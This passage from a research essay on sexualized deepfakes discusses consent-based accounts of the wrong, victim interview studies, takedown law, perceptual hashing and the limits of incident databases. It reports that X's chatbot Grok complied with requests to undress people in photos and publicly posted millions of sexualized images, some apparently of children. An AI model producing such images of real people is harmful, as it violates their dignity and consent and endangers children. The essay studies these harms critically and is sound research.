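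Later philosophers have argued that a deepfake can wrong someone without causing any harm. In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that people have a legitimate interest in deciding how others may use their image, and that a deepfake can override that authority even if it has no bad effects. Claire Benn reaches a similar conclusion by focusing on consent. According to Stone's summary in *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, she holds that using anyone's likeness in pornography requires that person's permission, even if AI generated the material.

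The main difficulty for these accounts is deciding what requires permission. If the boy needs Maya's permission for a deepfake that only he will see, does he also need it for a pencil sketch, or for a story in his diary? De Ruiter can answer that she is concerned with hyper-realistic images, but then she has to explain why realism matters when there is no one to deceive. One could answer that a file, unlike a fantasy, can leak. That is a good reason not to make the picture, but it explains only why making it was reckless, and the risk ended when the boy deleted the file. Even so, authority and consent explain Maya's personal complaint better than Öhman's account does, and some uncertainty about sketches is tolerable.

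Unlike a lasting harm, a wrong does not depend on anything that persists, such as a copy or a memory. If the boy wronged Maya by making the picture, that remains true after the picture is deleted and everyone has forgotten it. He may owe her an apology even if her life is no worse. A school that wants to reduce the harm has to consider what her classmates know and how they behave, which an apology may not change.

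### What a survey could ask

A skeptic could object that social knowledge is too vague to measure. In its strict form, it has infinitely many levels of people knowing what others know, and some philosophers doubt that people ever attain it. Most people lose track after two or three levels, so a researcher can't measure it by asking a 13-year-old whether she knows that everyone knows that everyone knows.

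However, the first two levels already contain most of the useful information, and both can be covered in plain questions. Have you seen the picture? Have you heard about it? How many of your classmates do you think know about it? How many of them do you think know that you do? A researcher could also ask Maya how many of her classmates she thinks have seen it. With honest answers, three of these numbers would distinguish the four cases:

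| Case | Pupils who saw it | Pupils who heard about it | Pupils who saw it, in Maya's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw it | All | All | All |
| Everyone thinks it exists | None | All | Depends on whether she believes the boast |
| The boy told nobody | Only the boy | None | None |
| The boy lied to Maya | Only the boy | None | All |

The pupils' estimates of what others know would show whether knowledge in the class is private or shared. If all thirty have seen the picture but each guesses that only three others have, their knowledge is still private, and none of them would yet expect the whole class to understand a joke about it.

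Social scientists have used paired questions like these for decades. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favored racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did. In Maya's class, a researcher could ask pupils whether they think less of her and how many classmates they believe do. If few pupils think less of her but most believe that many do, they may be avoiding her because they misjudge one another. Telling them the real figure might help more than repeating that the picture is fake.

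Questions about deeper levels are less reliable. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked people what fictional characters know about each other's knowledge. In one story, two neighbors see a car crash together. Participants were on average 76% certain that one neighbor was thinking "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", and still 73% certain of a version with six levels.

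In a second study, participants watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. When neither guard could see the other, the correct answer to these questions was essentially zero, but participants still gave average certainty ratings of 30% to 36%. Researchers who got a raw figure of 35% in a school survey would therefore need a comparison group to tell whether it meant anything. The mistake is easy to make, and two of the study's three researchers made a similar one while designing it before the third caught it.

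The studies also support using such questions. When the two guards saw the spill and each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that a belief with 18 levels was justified, compared with 17.5% when neither guard could see the other. The samples were small (60 and 57 people after exclusions), and participants judged fictional characters, not their own classmates. But the difference of 72 percentage points is large enough to suggest that people can tell public events from private ones.

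A survey can create the knowledge it is supposed to measure. Asking a whole class about a fake picture of a pupil would tell everyone that it exists, and asking the pupil could reveal a picture she had never heard of. Researchers could reduce this risk by asking about fake pictures of pupils without naming anyone, and by collecting answers privately. They would then learn how often such knowledge spreads in a school, but much less about what happened to any one pupil.

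## What people depicted in fakes report, and what removal changes

Surveys can measure how many pupils know about a picture, but researchers have mostly relied on long interviews to learn how it affected the person in it. Much of the detail comes from two interview studies, one mainly about real intimate images and the other about fakes.

### Five kinds of harm

*'It's Torture for the Soul'* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from 2017 and 2018 with 75 people, 25 each from the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. All had experienced image-based sexual abuse, meaning that someone had made or shared a nude or sexual image of them without consent, or had threatened to share one. Sixty-seven were women, and 51 were under 30. Very few of the cases involved altered images, so the study applies to deepfakes only to the extent that people react to a fake as they would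 to a real image.

The researchers describe five overlapping kinds of harm. The first, social rupture, divides a person's life into before and after. Anna (all names are pseudonyms) said she was nowhere near the person she had once been. She changed her hair color and put on weight so that people would not recognize her.

Most participants also described what the researchers call constancy, the feeling that the abuse never ends. Anna knew she would find the videos of herself if she looked on pornography websites. Maya said there would never be a day in her life when all of her images could be deleted. Stephen checked his phone so often that his work suffered.

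Existential threat is the fear of what may still happen. Whenever Heather got an email, she wondered whether someone was writing to tell her that her images had been shared. Louise took an overdose after someone threatened to release hers, and when she was interviewed she still did not know whether the person would do it. Other participants watched how people behaved toward them for signs that those people had seen the pictures.

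Many participants withdrew from other people, which the researchers call isolation. Faith cut off her friends and family and stayed in her room. Others closed their social media accounts or used them much less, and several women said they no longer trusted men. The last kind of harm, constrained liberty, is what people stop doing because they feel unsafe. Clara wore extra layers in the street and covered up her daughters too, although she thought the danger was probably small.

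Not all of this is lasting harm. Anna's videos were still online, so her sense that the abuse was continuing was accurate. Heather's fear could continue after the last copy is gone, because nobody can prove to her that it was the last one. Faith's isolation might not depend on copies, if it came from what her friends and family already knew. The researchers did not try to separate these possibilities. Just under a third of participants had also experienced the image abuse alongside other domestic abuse, which could cause much of the same distress.

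### Fifteen people depicted in fakes

Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, asked whether fakes cause harms that real images do not. In June 2024 they interviewed 15 Australian adults who had experienced sexualized deepfake abuse and 10 who had committed it. Their definition of this abuse includes threats to make or share a fake. Eleven of the 15 were women, and their ages ranged from 18 to 49.

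Much of what they described resembles the earlier interviews. Ashanti wanted to know that her image was completely gone, but thought nobody could guarantee that once a few people had received it. Kim said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." She stopped using social media and felt anxious about being in a room with people. Paige had been single for a very long time and wondered why a partner would want a photo of her.

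Participants also worried about who would believe the fakes. Someone had posted fakes of Taylor on a page in her name on OnlyFans, a site where people sell mostly sexual content. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side hustle. In the Sixth Ward Middle School case, it was unclear whether anyone believed the pictures were real, but the fake OnlyFans page had misled someone with influence over Taylor's job.

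Flynn and colleagues consider the burden of disproving the image the most distinctive harm. Someone whose real photo leaks can say that it was private, but someone depicted in a fake may also have to convince people that it is not her. Stella did not want to explain to a male police officer that the body in the pictures wasn't hers, and she did not know how the police could have confirmed it. The man who had sent her the fakes insisted that they showed her and told her that nobody else would know. Emilia found the experience hard partly because no one knew her photo was fake.

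Flynn and colleagues compared their participants' accounts with published research instead of interviewing a comparison group of people whose real images had leaked, so they cannot show that fakes are worse overall. Their narrower claim about the burden of proving that an image is fake is more convincing, because people in real photos don't face that burden. That burden probably matters less when the fake is obvious or everyone knows who made it.

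The effects on family were often concrete. Kim's mother started getting messages, and Kim was embarrassed that her mother was seeing all of it. Ashanti had to involve her parents, which strained family relationships. The examples from work are mostly fears. When an employer told Ashanti it would do background checks, she imagined having to explain the image to someone in corporate life, though she thought it very unlikely to come up. Kim works with children in a rural area and worried that someone would report her as unsuitable. These fears can do damage even if they never come true, for example by keeping someone from applying for a job.

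A threat to share an intimate image can cause harm even if no one shares it. Zara described "really bad anxiety" because someone could share such an image at any time. Making this kind of threat usually used to require a real intimate photo or the skill to fake one, but now an ordinary portrait and an app are enough. The threat is credible even if no fake exists yet, and deleting one fake does not end it, because the person making the threat can create another.

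Interviews with the ten perpetrators suggest how little thought can go into making a fake. Luca googled for a tool, clicked on one in a list and uploaded the picture. Malik was surprised at how easy it was and did not think about what he had done until he got home. John said he and the others had not really cared about the woman's side, because they did not expect the image to get back to her. All ten were willing to discuss what they did with a researcher, so their accounts may leave out the most malicious cases. The man who sent the fakes to Stella clearly wanted her to see them.

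Flynn and colleagues suggest that well-timed prompts and warnings could make people like Malik stop and think, though they acknowledge that the evidence is still emerging. A warning would presumably do little to stop someone who intends to frighten the person depicted.

### How common the abuse is

The share of people who report having been victims of fakes varies widely between surveys. In studies cited by Flynn and colleagues, it ranged from about 1.8% to 14.1% of adults. The child-safety organization Thorn found a rate of 6% among 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. In a 2026 survey by Chad Steel, 36.3% of respondents aged 13 to 17 said someone had used AI to create sexual images of them without consent.

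Chance can't explain a sixfold difference. If Thorn's respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be only about 1.3 percentage points. The surveys covered different age ranges, and the abuse may have become more common between them, but neither seems likely to explain most of the gap. Differences in how the researchers recruited and questioned teenagers probably matter more.

Reported rates for adults differ partly because surveys define the abuse differently. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in which over 14% said that somebody had created, distributed or threatened to distribute a digitally altered sexual image of them. A crude edit like the one of Tarran Frost would count. The survey also predates today's image generators, so most of the cases probably did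 not involve AI. A survey of the same people that asked only about AI-generated pictures would have found fewer victims.

All of these surveys miss people who don't know that a fake of them exists. They also count someone who laughed off a fake the same as someone who left school because of it.

### What interviews can show

Interviews are good for discovering kinds of harm. A researcher who had never spoken to Stella might not think to ask about proving that an image is fake. Interviews also avoid relying on outsiders to judge how much someone has suffered. According to Flynn and colleagues, a study in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States found that people thought male victims of sexualized deepfakes were less harmed than female victims, and Black women less harmed than Asian or white women.

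But these interviews can't show what share of people depicted suffer each kind of harm, or how badly. McGlynn and colleagues found participants partly through Facebook advertisements and victim-support organizations, and people who had felt little effect had less reason to respond. Flynn's team recruited through a company that invited people from its database, which should reduce this problem because those people had not signed up to talk about abuse. Still, only 33 people came forward and said they were eligible, and 25 took part.

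Even in these samples, experiences varied. McGlynn and colleagues report social rupture for "a significant number, though not all" of their participants and warn against expecting everyone to react the same way. Some of those who suffered most also described recovering. Anna, who called the experience "torture for the soul", spoke of rebuilding a new version of herself.

Both teams interviewed each person once. A participant may correctly remember being anxious for years, but one interview can't show when it eased or what helped. Flynn and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time.

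### Two ways to report a picture on X

Many victims and their families want first to get the images removed, according to *From digital harm to recovery*, which describes a first-aid protocol for online sexual abuse. Until recently, whether they succeeded depended heavily on which form they used to request removal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter. They generated nude images of five fictional women, checked that the faces did not match real people, and posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They reported 25 copies as nonconsensual nudity, which X's rules prohibited, and the other 25 as copyright infringement. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, requires platforms to remove infringing material.

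Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement, but it removed none of the other 25 within three weeks. It temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted the images reported for copyright infringement and did not notify the other accounts.

The sample is smaller than it looks, because X seemed to process reports in batches and removed all the images of the same woman reported for copyright within minutes of each other. It may be more accurate to count five removals in five cases under the copyright procedure and none in five under the other, which is still a clear difference. The posts came from new accounts and had about eight views each, so X might have acted differently on a picture that thousands of people were sharing. The test also predates the current law, so it does not show how X handles such reports now.

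Copyright is a poor way for most people depicted in fakes to get them removed. The copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, so a woman may have a claim if the fake uses her selfie, but not if it uses a school portrait. X also passed on the complaint, including the complainant's name and street address, to the user who had posted the image, so someone hiding from an abusive former partner could hardly use this process.

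Copyright complaints were much less effective on other sites. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such complaints about intimate images across web hosts and found that only 4% of the reported addresses were taken down within 48 hours. Smaller websites received more of the complaints about noncommercial images than large platforms did.

### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gives people depicted in sexual images a right to removal that does not depend on copyright. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to provide a way to request removal and take down an intimate image shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The duty covers fake images as well as real ones, according to the agency's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts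 now* (2026). Platforms must also remove identical copies, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. In Li and colleagues' pretests, by contrast, X left a duplicate online even when the same account had posted it.

Enforcement so far has consisted mostly of letters. Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, of their obligations, according to Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement*. The FTC later warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from a person in a photo, that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests. Each violation could cost up to $53,088. These warnings were not formal findings. They concerned the removal of pictures from the companies' platforms, so a company could set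 up a removal process while its tool kept producing new pictures.

The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) explains what to do if a platform has not responded after 48 hours. The agency does not seem to have announced a lawsuit over the 48-hour duty as of October, so it is too early to tell how it will treat a platform that ignores requests.

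The 48 hours begin when the platform receives the request, not when someone posts the image. Suppose a boy posts a fake at 8 a.m. on Monday. The girl in it hears about it on Wednesday, finds the post and requests its removal at 8 p.m. The platform then has until 8 p.m. on Friday, four and a half days after the image went up.

How many viewers that prevents depends on how quickly people lose interest. If the number of new views halves every h days, the share of all views still to come after t days is

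share prevented by removal = (1/2)^(t/h)

If views halve every day, removal after four and a half days prevents only about 4% of them, while removal after 25 hours would prevent 49%. Li and colleagues cite research showing that online content peaks within 30 hours, so for an ordinary social media post the law may often take effect too late to prevent most views. Views don't fall this way on a pornography site where people keep finding a video through search. If a video gets ten views a day for years, removing it after a week prevents nearly all of them.

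Some sites are outside the law's practical reach. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one deepfake forum that apparently honors no removal requests, changes its technical providers and has infrastructure linked to Belize. Another forum seems to comply with requests, at least after the fact. The removal duty also applies only to platforms, so it doesn't cover copies that viewers have saved on their phones.

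A fast deadline could also harm other people. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Hindi (2026) quotes Qiwei Li, lead author of the X study, who thinks legal pressure could make platforms act but warns of collateral damage. A platform that has two days to decide and faces a large fine for leaving an image up may also remove lawful images.

### Digital fingerprints

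The person depicted should not have to report every new copy of a picture, and hashing can help. A program turns the image into a short string of bits, called a hash or fingerprint, and platforms store the hash instead of the picture. When a user uploads an image, the platform computes its hash and compares it with those on a list. If two hashes are close enough, the platform can block the upload before anyone sees it. StopNCII, a service for adults, shares hashes with participating companies. The FTC recommends hashing to keep removed images from reappearing, according to the National Law Review.

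An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. If d(a, b) is the number of bits that differ between fingerprints a and b, the images match when

d(a, b) ≤ t

The platform has to choose t. Suppose fingerprints have 64 bits and t is 8. A resized copy that differs in three bits would be blocked, but a cropped copy that differs in 20 would get through. Raising t to 20 would catch the cropped copy but would also block unrelated pictures. If unrelated fingerprints differed at random, about 0.2% of pairs would match, and with a million fingerprints on the list, almost every innocent upload would match something. With t at 8, only about one innocent upload in 3,600 would. (Real fingerprints are not random, so actual error rates would differ.)

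Li and colleagues call hashing only a partial solution because people can edit an image and upload it again. With generative AI, someone who has the original portrait can also make a new fake in a different pose, and its fingerprint will have little in common with the old one's. Hashing also requires a copy of the image, so the Louisiana girls who had only heard about their pictures would have had nothing to fingerprint.

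### What removal leaves

Removal prevents some new people from seeing a fake, and it probably brings some relief. Ashanti said the kind of support she would have liked was knowing that her image was completely gone. Platforms can confirm that they have deleted a post, but not that nobody saved it.

Research on another group suggests the fear can continue after deletion. *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, a review of research on child sexual abuse involving technology, found fear about the permanence of images in all nine studies with interview evidence. One participant said, "You can delete it, but it's never fully deleted." Many of these images recorded real abuse, so the fear may be stronger than for an adult depicted in a fake. But in both cases, people have the fear because someone could upload the image again at any time.

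How much removal could help depends on the harm the person is suffering. The examples below come from Flynn and colleagues' interviews, but the likely effects of removal are inferences, since the researchers did not measure them.

| Problem | Likely effect of removing every known copy |
|---|---|
| Ashanti fears that a future employer will find the image | Lower risk, but she cannot be certain that no copy is left |
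| Taylor's manager thought the fake page was hers | No effect on his belief, but other colleagues could no longer find the page |
| Kim is embarrassed that her mother saw the messages | Little, because her mother already knows |
| Zara fears that someone will share a fake | Little, if that person can keep a copy or make another |
| Stella has come to feel partly responsible | Little directly |

Other people's reactions can add harm that removal does not address. *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people*, a systematic review, concludes that blaming the victim can make the outcomes worse. A friend who thinks Stella brought the abuse on herself can still think so after the fakes are gone.

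Getting an image removed also takes work. In Hindi's article, Li points out that survivors still have to search for the images, document them, submit reports, check the results and start again when an image appears on a new site. They may see the image again each time they search. The Berkman Klein Center's *Mapping the Burden* describes the reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

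To study how a removal service might affect people in distress, Lee and Koh (2026), in *Designing a Trauma-Informed Safety by Design Framework*, invented three users based on published research and went through the service step by step from each user's point of view. They expected, for example, that one woman would feel shame when submitting her image's digital fingerprint, and that another would give up because she could not save her progress. They recommend previews, a way to pause, and clear information about what happens next. Eight psychology students found the proposals plausible, but no victims tested them.

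The most useful evidence would compare people whose images were removed quickly with similar people whose images stayed online longer. Neither the interview studies nor the tests on X made this comparison, and published research that does is hard to find. Li and colleagues measured how long the pictures stayed up, but they couldn't measure distress because the women in the pictures were not real.

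Simply comparing people whose images were removed quickly with people whose images were removed later could also be misleading. An image on one large platform is easier to remove than one that has spread to 20 small sites, and fewer people have probably seen it from the start. People with supportive families or money for a lawyer may get images removed sooner and also recover better for other reasons. Both differences would make quick removal look more helpful than it is. But people who are especially distressed may report their images sooner, which would make quick removal look less helpful than it is.

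## What incident reports record and leave out

Researchers who want to compare people whose images came down quickly with people whose images stayed up would first have to find them. Incident databases are an obvious place to look, because each record starts with a real event rather than a tester's request. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both are useful for finding cases, but neither follows a case for long.

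### Two ways to build a record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database for human editors to review. Each report is a source document, usually a news article, that editors attach to an entry about the incident. In September 2024 the database held just over 3,000 reports covering about 750 incidents (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, according to its director, McGregor (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

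*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They file material as an "issue" if the harm has not happened yet or nobody has detected it. They normally leave out errors that a model makes only in testing. The failures that output-based misuse evaluations count are therefore not incidents until someone uses a model to hurt a person.

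An editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, picks one date, and lists the developer, the deployer (whoever used the system), the harmed parties and the systems involved. None of these core fields covers how long the harm lasted. Editors can add a note about later developments, but Atherton and McGregor make this optional and warn against turning the description into "a rolling news digest." That is sensible for a database meant to prevent similar incidents, because how an incident began usually matters more for prevention than how the victim was doing a year later.

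The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor (AIM) relies mainly on language models to process news reports. The reports come from Event Registry, a service that collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small OpenAI model filters out the irrelevant ones, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies each article separately, and the majority label becomes the event's final label. Another model writes the title, summary and other fields from three articles, and checks whether the event belongs with one already in AIM.

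The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This definition of hazard is narrower than the usual one because it excludes lasting conditions, such as a model's tendency to comply with requests to undress people in photos.

AIM adds new articles to a record for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that AIM will probably treat later articles as a separate event, so a harm that makes the news three times in a year may look like three incidents.

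| | AI Incident Database | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports that anyone can submit | News articles |
| Author of the entry | Human editors, with some machine classification | Language models |
| Harmed parties | Named people or specific groups | Broad groups such as "Workers" |
| Duration of the harm | No core field | No field |
| Later developments | Optional notes and attached responses | Articles from the first four days |

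### The Pikesville entries

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 675* covers an audio clip that cloned the voice of Eric Eiswert, the Pikesville principal. It names Eiswert and the athletic director who made the clip, and mentions the threats, Eiswert's leave and the director's four-month jail sentence. An editor added the jail term a year after the arrest, so an entry can include later developments if someone updates it.

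The entry is dated January 15, 2024, two days before people began sharing the clip, with no note explaining why. The description also refers to Dazhon Darien "pleading guilty", although he entered an Alford plea, which does not admit guilt. These errors are small, but the description also omits facts that matter more for judging how long the harm lasted: Eiswert's lawsuit against the school district, his return to work as a principal, and the neighbor who still talked about the clip as though it were real.

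AIM has at least two records of the Eiswert case. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Impersonation Leads to Lawsuit Against Baltimore County Schools* is based on articles from January 2025, and its *Baltimore Official Sentenced for AI Deepfake Framing of School Principal* (2025) is based on articles from April 2025. Anyone counting AIM's incidents would count the case twice unless they recognized Eiswert's name.

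The summary of the sentencing refers to "audio and video recordings", but there was only audio. It also states that Darien pleaded guilty, even though one of the headlines listed below it reports an Alford plea. More seriously, the summary of the lawsuit is worded as if Eiswert were suing both the school system and Darien for creating and distributing the fake. His complaint against the district was that it removed him from his job and failed to correct the record. The summary omits the failure to correct the record, the one allegation that bears directly on why people went on believing the clip.

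Both records accurately list "Reputational" and "Psychological" among the types of harm. But AIM's severity field contains only "AI incident" in both, so readers can't use it to tell a brief harm from the loss of a career.

### The Louisiana entry

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1315* (2025) covers the case at Sixth Ward Middle School. An editor created it on December 24, 2025, two days after the Associated Press published its investigation and four months after the fight on the bus. Its only two reports are AP articles. According to an editor's note, the incident is dated August 26 because that is the earliest date on which school officials reportedly knew about the pictures. This rule is reasonable, but it leaves out the time the pictures were circulating before the girls told an adult.

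The description mentions "ongoing harassment and psychological harm" and ends with the girl's expulsion, the only punishment it includes. It leaves out that, by the time it was written, detectives had charged two boys and the school board had let her return in November. The list of harmed parties includes students, families and "Epistemic integrity", but has no category for the two adults also shown in the pictures.

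Later events are missing too. Local officials received threats and harassing calls during the investigation, according to Audacy's *Sheriff*. Curtis reported that the case led to new legislation in 2026. "Ongoing" was probably right in December 2025, but a reader a year later can't tell whether the harassment stopped that winter or continues.

Software assigned both this entry and the Pikesville one to "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". This is correct, because the MIT taxonomy that the database uses includes humiliating and sexual imagery in that category. However, a researcher can't use the category to separate sexualized deepfakes from investment scams. The database also suggests three similar incidents, based on the similarity of their texts: a skating rink's facial recognition error, a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber, and a security robot that rolled over a child.

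Errors can also come from news reports. The same Audacy article reported eight pictures of the 13-year-old and two of adults. The joint statement published by the Lafourche Parish School District refers to images of eight female students and two adults. A summary based on the Audacy article alone would have left out seven of the girls. Human editors can also make this mistake, but Atherton and McGregor tell them to prefer primary documents and look for conflicting accounts.

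### How a case becomes a record

The Louisiana case reached a database because a video of the fight caused outrage, which led to the search warrants. Audacy's *Middle schooler generated AI nudes of classmates, Lafourche authorities say* reports that the sheriff's statement on the first charges came after the case had been "publicized at last week's meeting" of the school board. Local coverage followed, then the AP's investigation, then the database entry. If the girl had cried on the bus instead of fighting, there might have been no video, warrants or entry, although the pictures would have been the same.

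The four reports from 2024 in the Pikesville entry are all about the arrest. AIM's two records begin with a lawsuit and a sentencing. Most fakes never lead to such events, but journalists have good reasons to wait for them, since a police charge gives them an official source and some protection against publishing a false accusation.

Schools handle many cases internally. Banerji (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*, interviewed two Illinois principals who bring in police when they think an investigation is warranted. One of them, Jeff Wardle, also holds "reentry meetings", where a suspended student talks with the student they hurt before the two share a classroom again. If that works, reporters have nothing to cover. Databases therefore probably overrepresent cases that schools handled badly, which would make the typical harm look worse than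 it is. They also miss victims who told nobody and got no help, which would make it look milder. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harm inside private organizations. They also warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates.

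Trends are unreliable for a related reason:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that reach the news × share that the database picks up

If the number of fakes in schools doubled but editors covered half as large a share of them, the number of AIM records would stay the same. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sensibly presents AIM's data as evidence about media attention. It sorts the records into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage is growing while others' is shrinking. A theme's share can shrink even as its cases increase, if another theme grows faster.

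### What schools know about

Surveys suggest that the databases hold only a tiny fraction of school cases. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey, 40% of students and 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school being shared in the past school year, according to EdCal's *Survey* (2025). In Britain, almost one in four secondary teachers said a pupil at their school had made an AI-generated sexual image of a classmate, according to Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images*.

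These are percentages of people, not of schools or cases, so one widely known picture at a school with 2,000 pupils could produce hundreds of "yes" answers. The American question was also not limited to sexual images. But the gap is too large for these two facts to explain. If only 2% of the nearly 100,000 public schools in the United States had one case a year, there would be about 2,000 cases annually. By comparison, the Louisiana entry was number 1,315 in the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI harm in every country.

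Teachers are probably missing cases as well. The difference between 40% and 29% suggests that students know about some deepfakes that staff don't. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) describes an EdWeek Research Center survey which found that many educators aren't well versed in the risk of deepfakes. A teacher who doesn't know what these apps can do may mistake a girl's complaint for gossip, and then neither a survey of teachers nor a database will count the incident.

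An earlier survey by the same center came closer to measuring lasting belief. In September 2024, 67% of more than 1,100 educators thought a deepfake had misled their students, but only 9% said they had been misled by one themselves, according to Education Week (2024). Both numbers are doubtful, because people who are still fooled don't know it, and people suspect teenagers of being gullible more readily than they suspect themselves. But editors would almost never record false beliefs of this kind as incidents, because they need a specific event with an identifiable harm.

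### Counting Grok's images

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Grok posted the results publicly, which gave researchers a rare chance to count outputs directly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted between December 29 and January 8, and used an AI tool to help classify them. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) reports that about 65% of the sample was sexualized, which scales up to roughly three million images in 11 days. About 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

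Sampling error is small for the total, which could be off by about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so its 95% range is relatively wide, from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" matters more than sampling error for both estimates. The center included photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear, along with more explicit ones. The New York Times counted only sexualized images of women and reported a lower figure, at least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million images over nine days.

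A count like this provides something that a misuse test can't:

prohibited images = violation rate × number of requests

A test estimates only the violation rate. Even at a rate of 1%, which would look good on a system card, 4.6 million requests would produce 46,000 prohibited images. The Grok figures show how much sexualized material a widely used system made public and are far better evidence of scale than any collection of news stories.

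Image counts don't show how many people were harmed. Three million images could show three million people once each, or 30,000 people a hundred times each. The center did not analyze the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photos of real people from pictures of invented people, or from pictures users requested of themselves. The count also leaves out who saw an image, whether the person depicted learned of it, and what happened to them afterwards.

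Its one piece of evidence on surviving copies is that 29% of the sampled sexualized images of children were still publicly available in posts on X on January 15, a week after the sampling period ended. Nobody could check what viewers remembered in a similar way.

Incident records have nearly the opposite weakness. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate entry for every post or image in a campaign, so an editor could correctly file all three million images under a single incident. A few records count both images and people. The OECD's AIM entry *AI Deepfake Porn Scandal at US School* (2025) lists 347 images and videos and 60 victims at a private school in Pennsylvania, or about six files per person. Its summary mentions concern about "long-term impacts on victims' privacy and dignity", but AIM has nowhere to record whether those impacts occurred.

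### What incident reports are good for

Incident reports are still useful despite these gaps, because a single well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm occurs, which no number of test results can do. After the Pikesville case, nobody could reasonably dismiss voice cloning in a workplace feud as far-fetched.

Incident reports can also reveal paths to harm that test designers did not foresee. A tester might well check whether a voice model will imitate a real person without consent, but would be less likely to predict that a listener would compare the clip with genuine recordings and become more convinced by it, or that Snapchat's automatic deletion would lead a principal to doubt the girls in the pictures. Developers can't fix either problem with a better filter, but they could at least consider such cases when they decide how serious a failure is.

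In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Nahema Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, sorted about 200 cases from news reports between January 2023 and March 2024 into a taxonomy of tactics. In nearly nine out of ten, people used a system's ordinary abilities, often to imitate or fabricate a person, rather than attacking the system. This was a useful corrective at a time when much safety research was about elaborate jailbreaks. The tools have changed a great deal since, so the proportions are now of historical interest. The taxonomy classified what people did with AI, but not what happened to the people affected.

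Incident reports also take little work to compile, because journalists have already done the reporting and AIM processes a day's news with almost no human labor. Using so little labor makes AIM less accurate, as the nonexistent Pikesville video shows. AIM also labels some material an incident even though it describes no particular event. The OECD's *AI-Generated Videos Cause Misinformation and Legal Violations in China*, for example, names no victim, date or video. An editor at the AI Incident Database would probably have filed it as an issue.

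### Proposals for better follow-up

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an older proposal from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a government agency to investigate incidents. The OECD is now developing open submissions for AIM and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Open submissions could help most with school cases, because a parent could report one that never made the news. But someone would have to verify these reports without a journalist's work to rely on, and most victims would have little reason to submit one. Court rulings would add later developments, but only for the few cases that reach court.

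McGregor presented two newer projects at a May 2026 workshop of NIST, the US standards agency. One uses incomplete reports to estimate how many incidents are happening now, with methods that epidemiologists use to estimate infections. He said this is possible "but also super hard." In the other, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues examine whether harm and exposure are each rising or falling. For self-driving cars, exposure is the number of miles driven, so crashes can increase even if there are fewer per mile.

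For deepfakes, the natural equivalent of mileage would be the number of images people generate of real individuals, but companies rarely publish that number, and nobody can count images made with free software on a home computer. Even with good data, both projects would track only rates across a population. They could show that sexualized deepfakes in schools had become twice as common, but not whether a girl depicted in one was still avoiding the cafeteria a year later.

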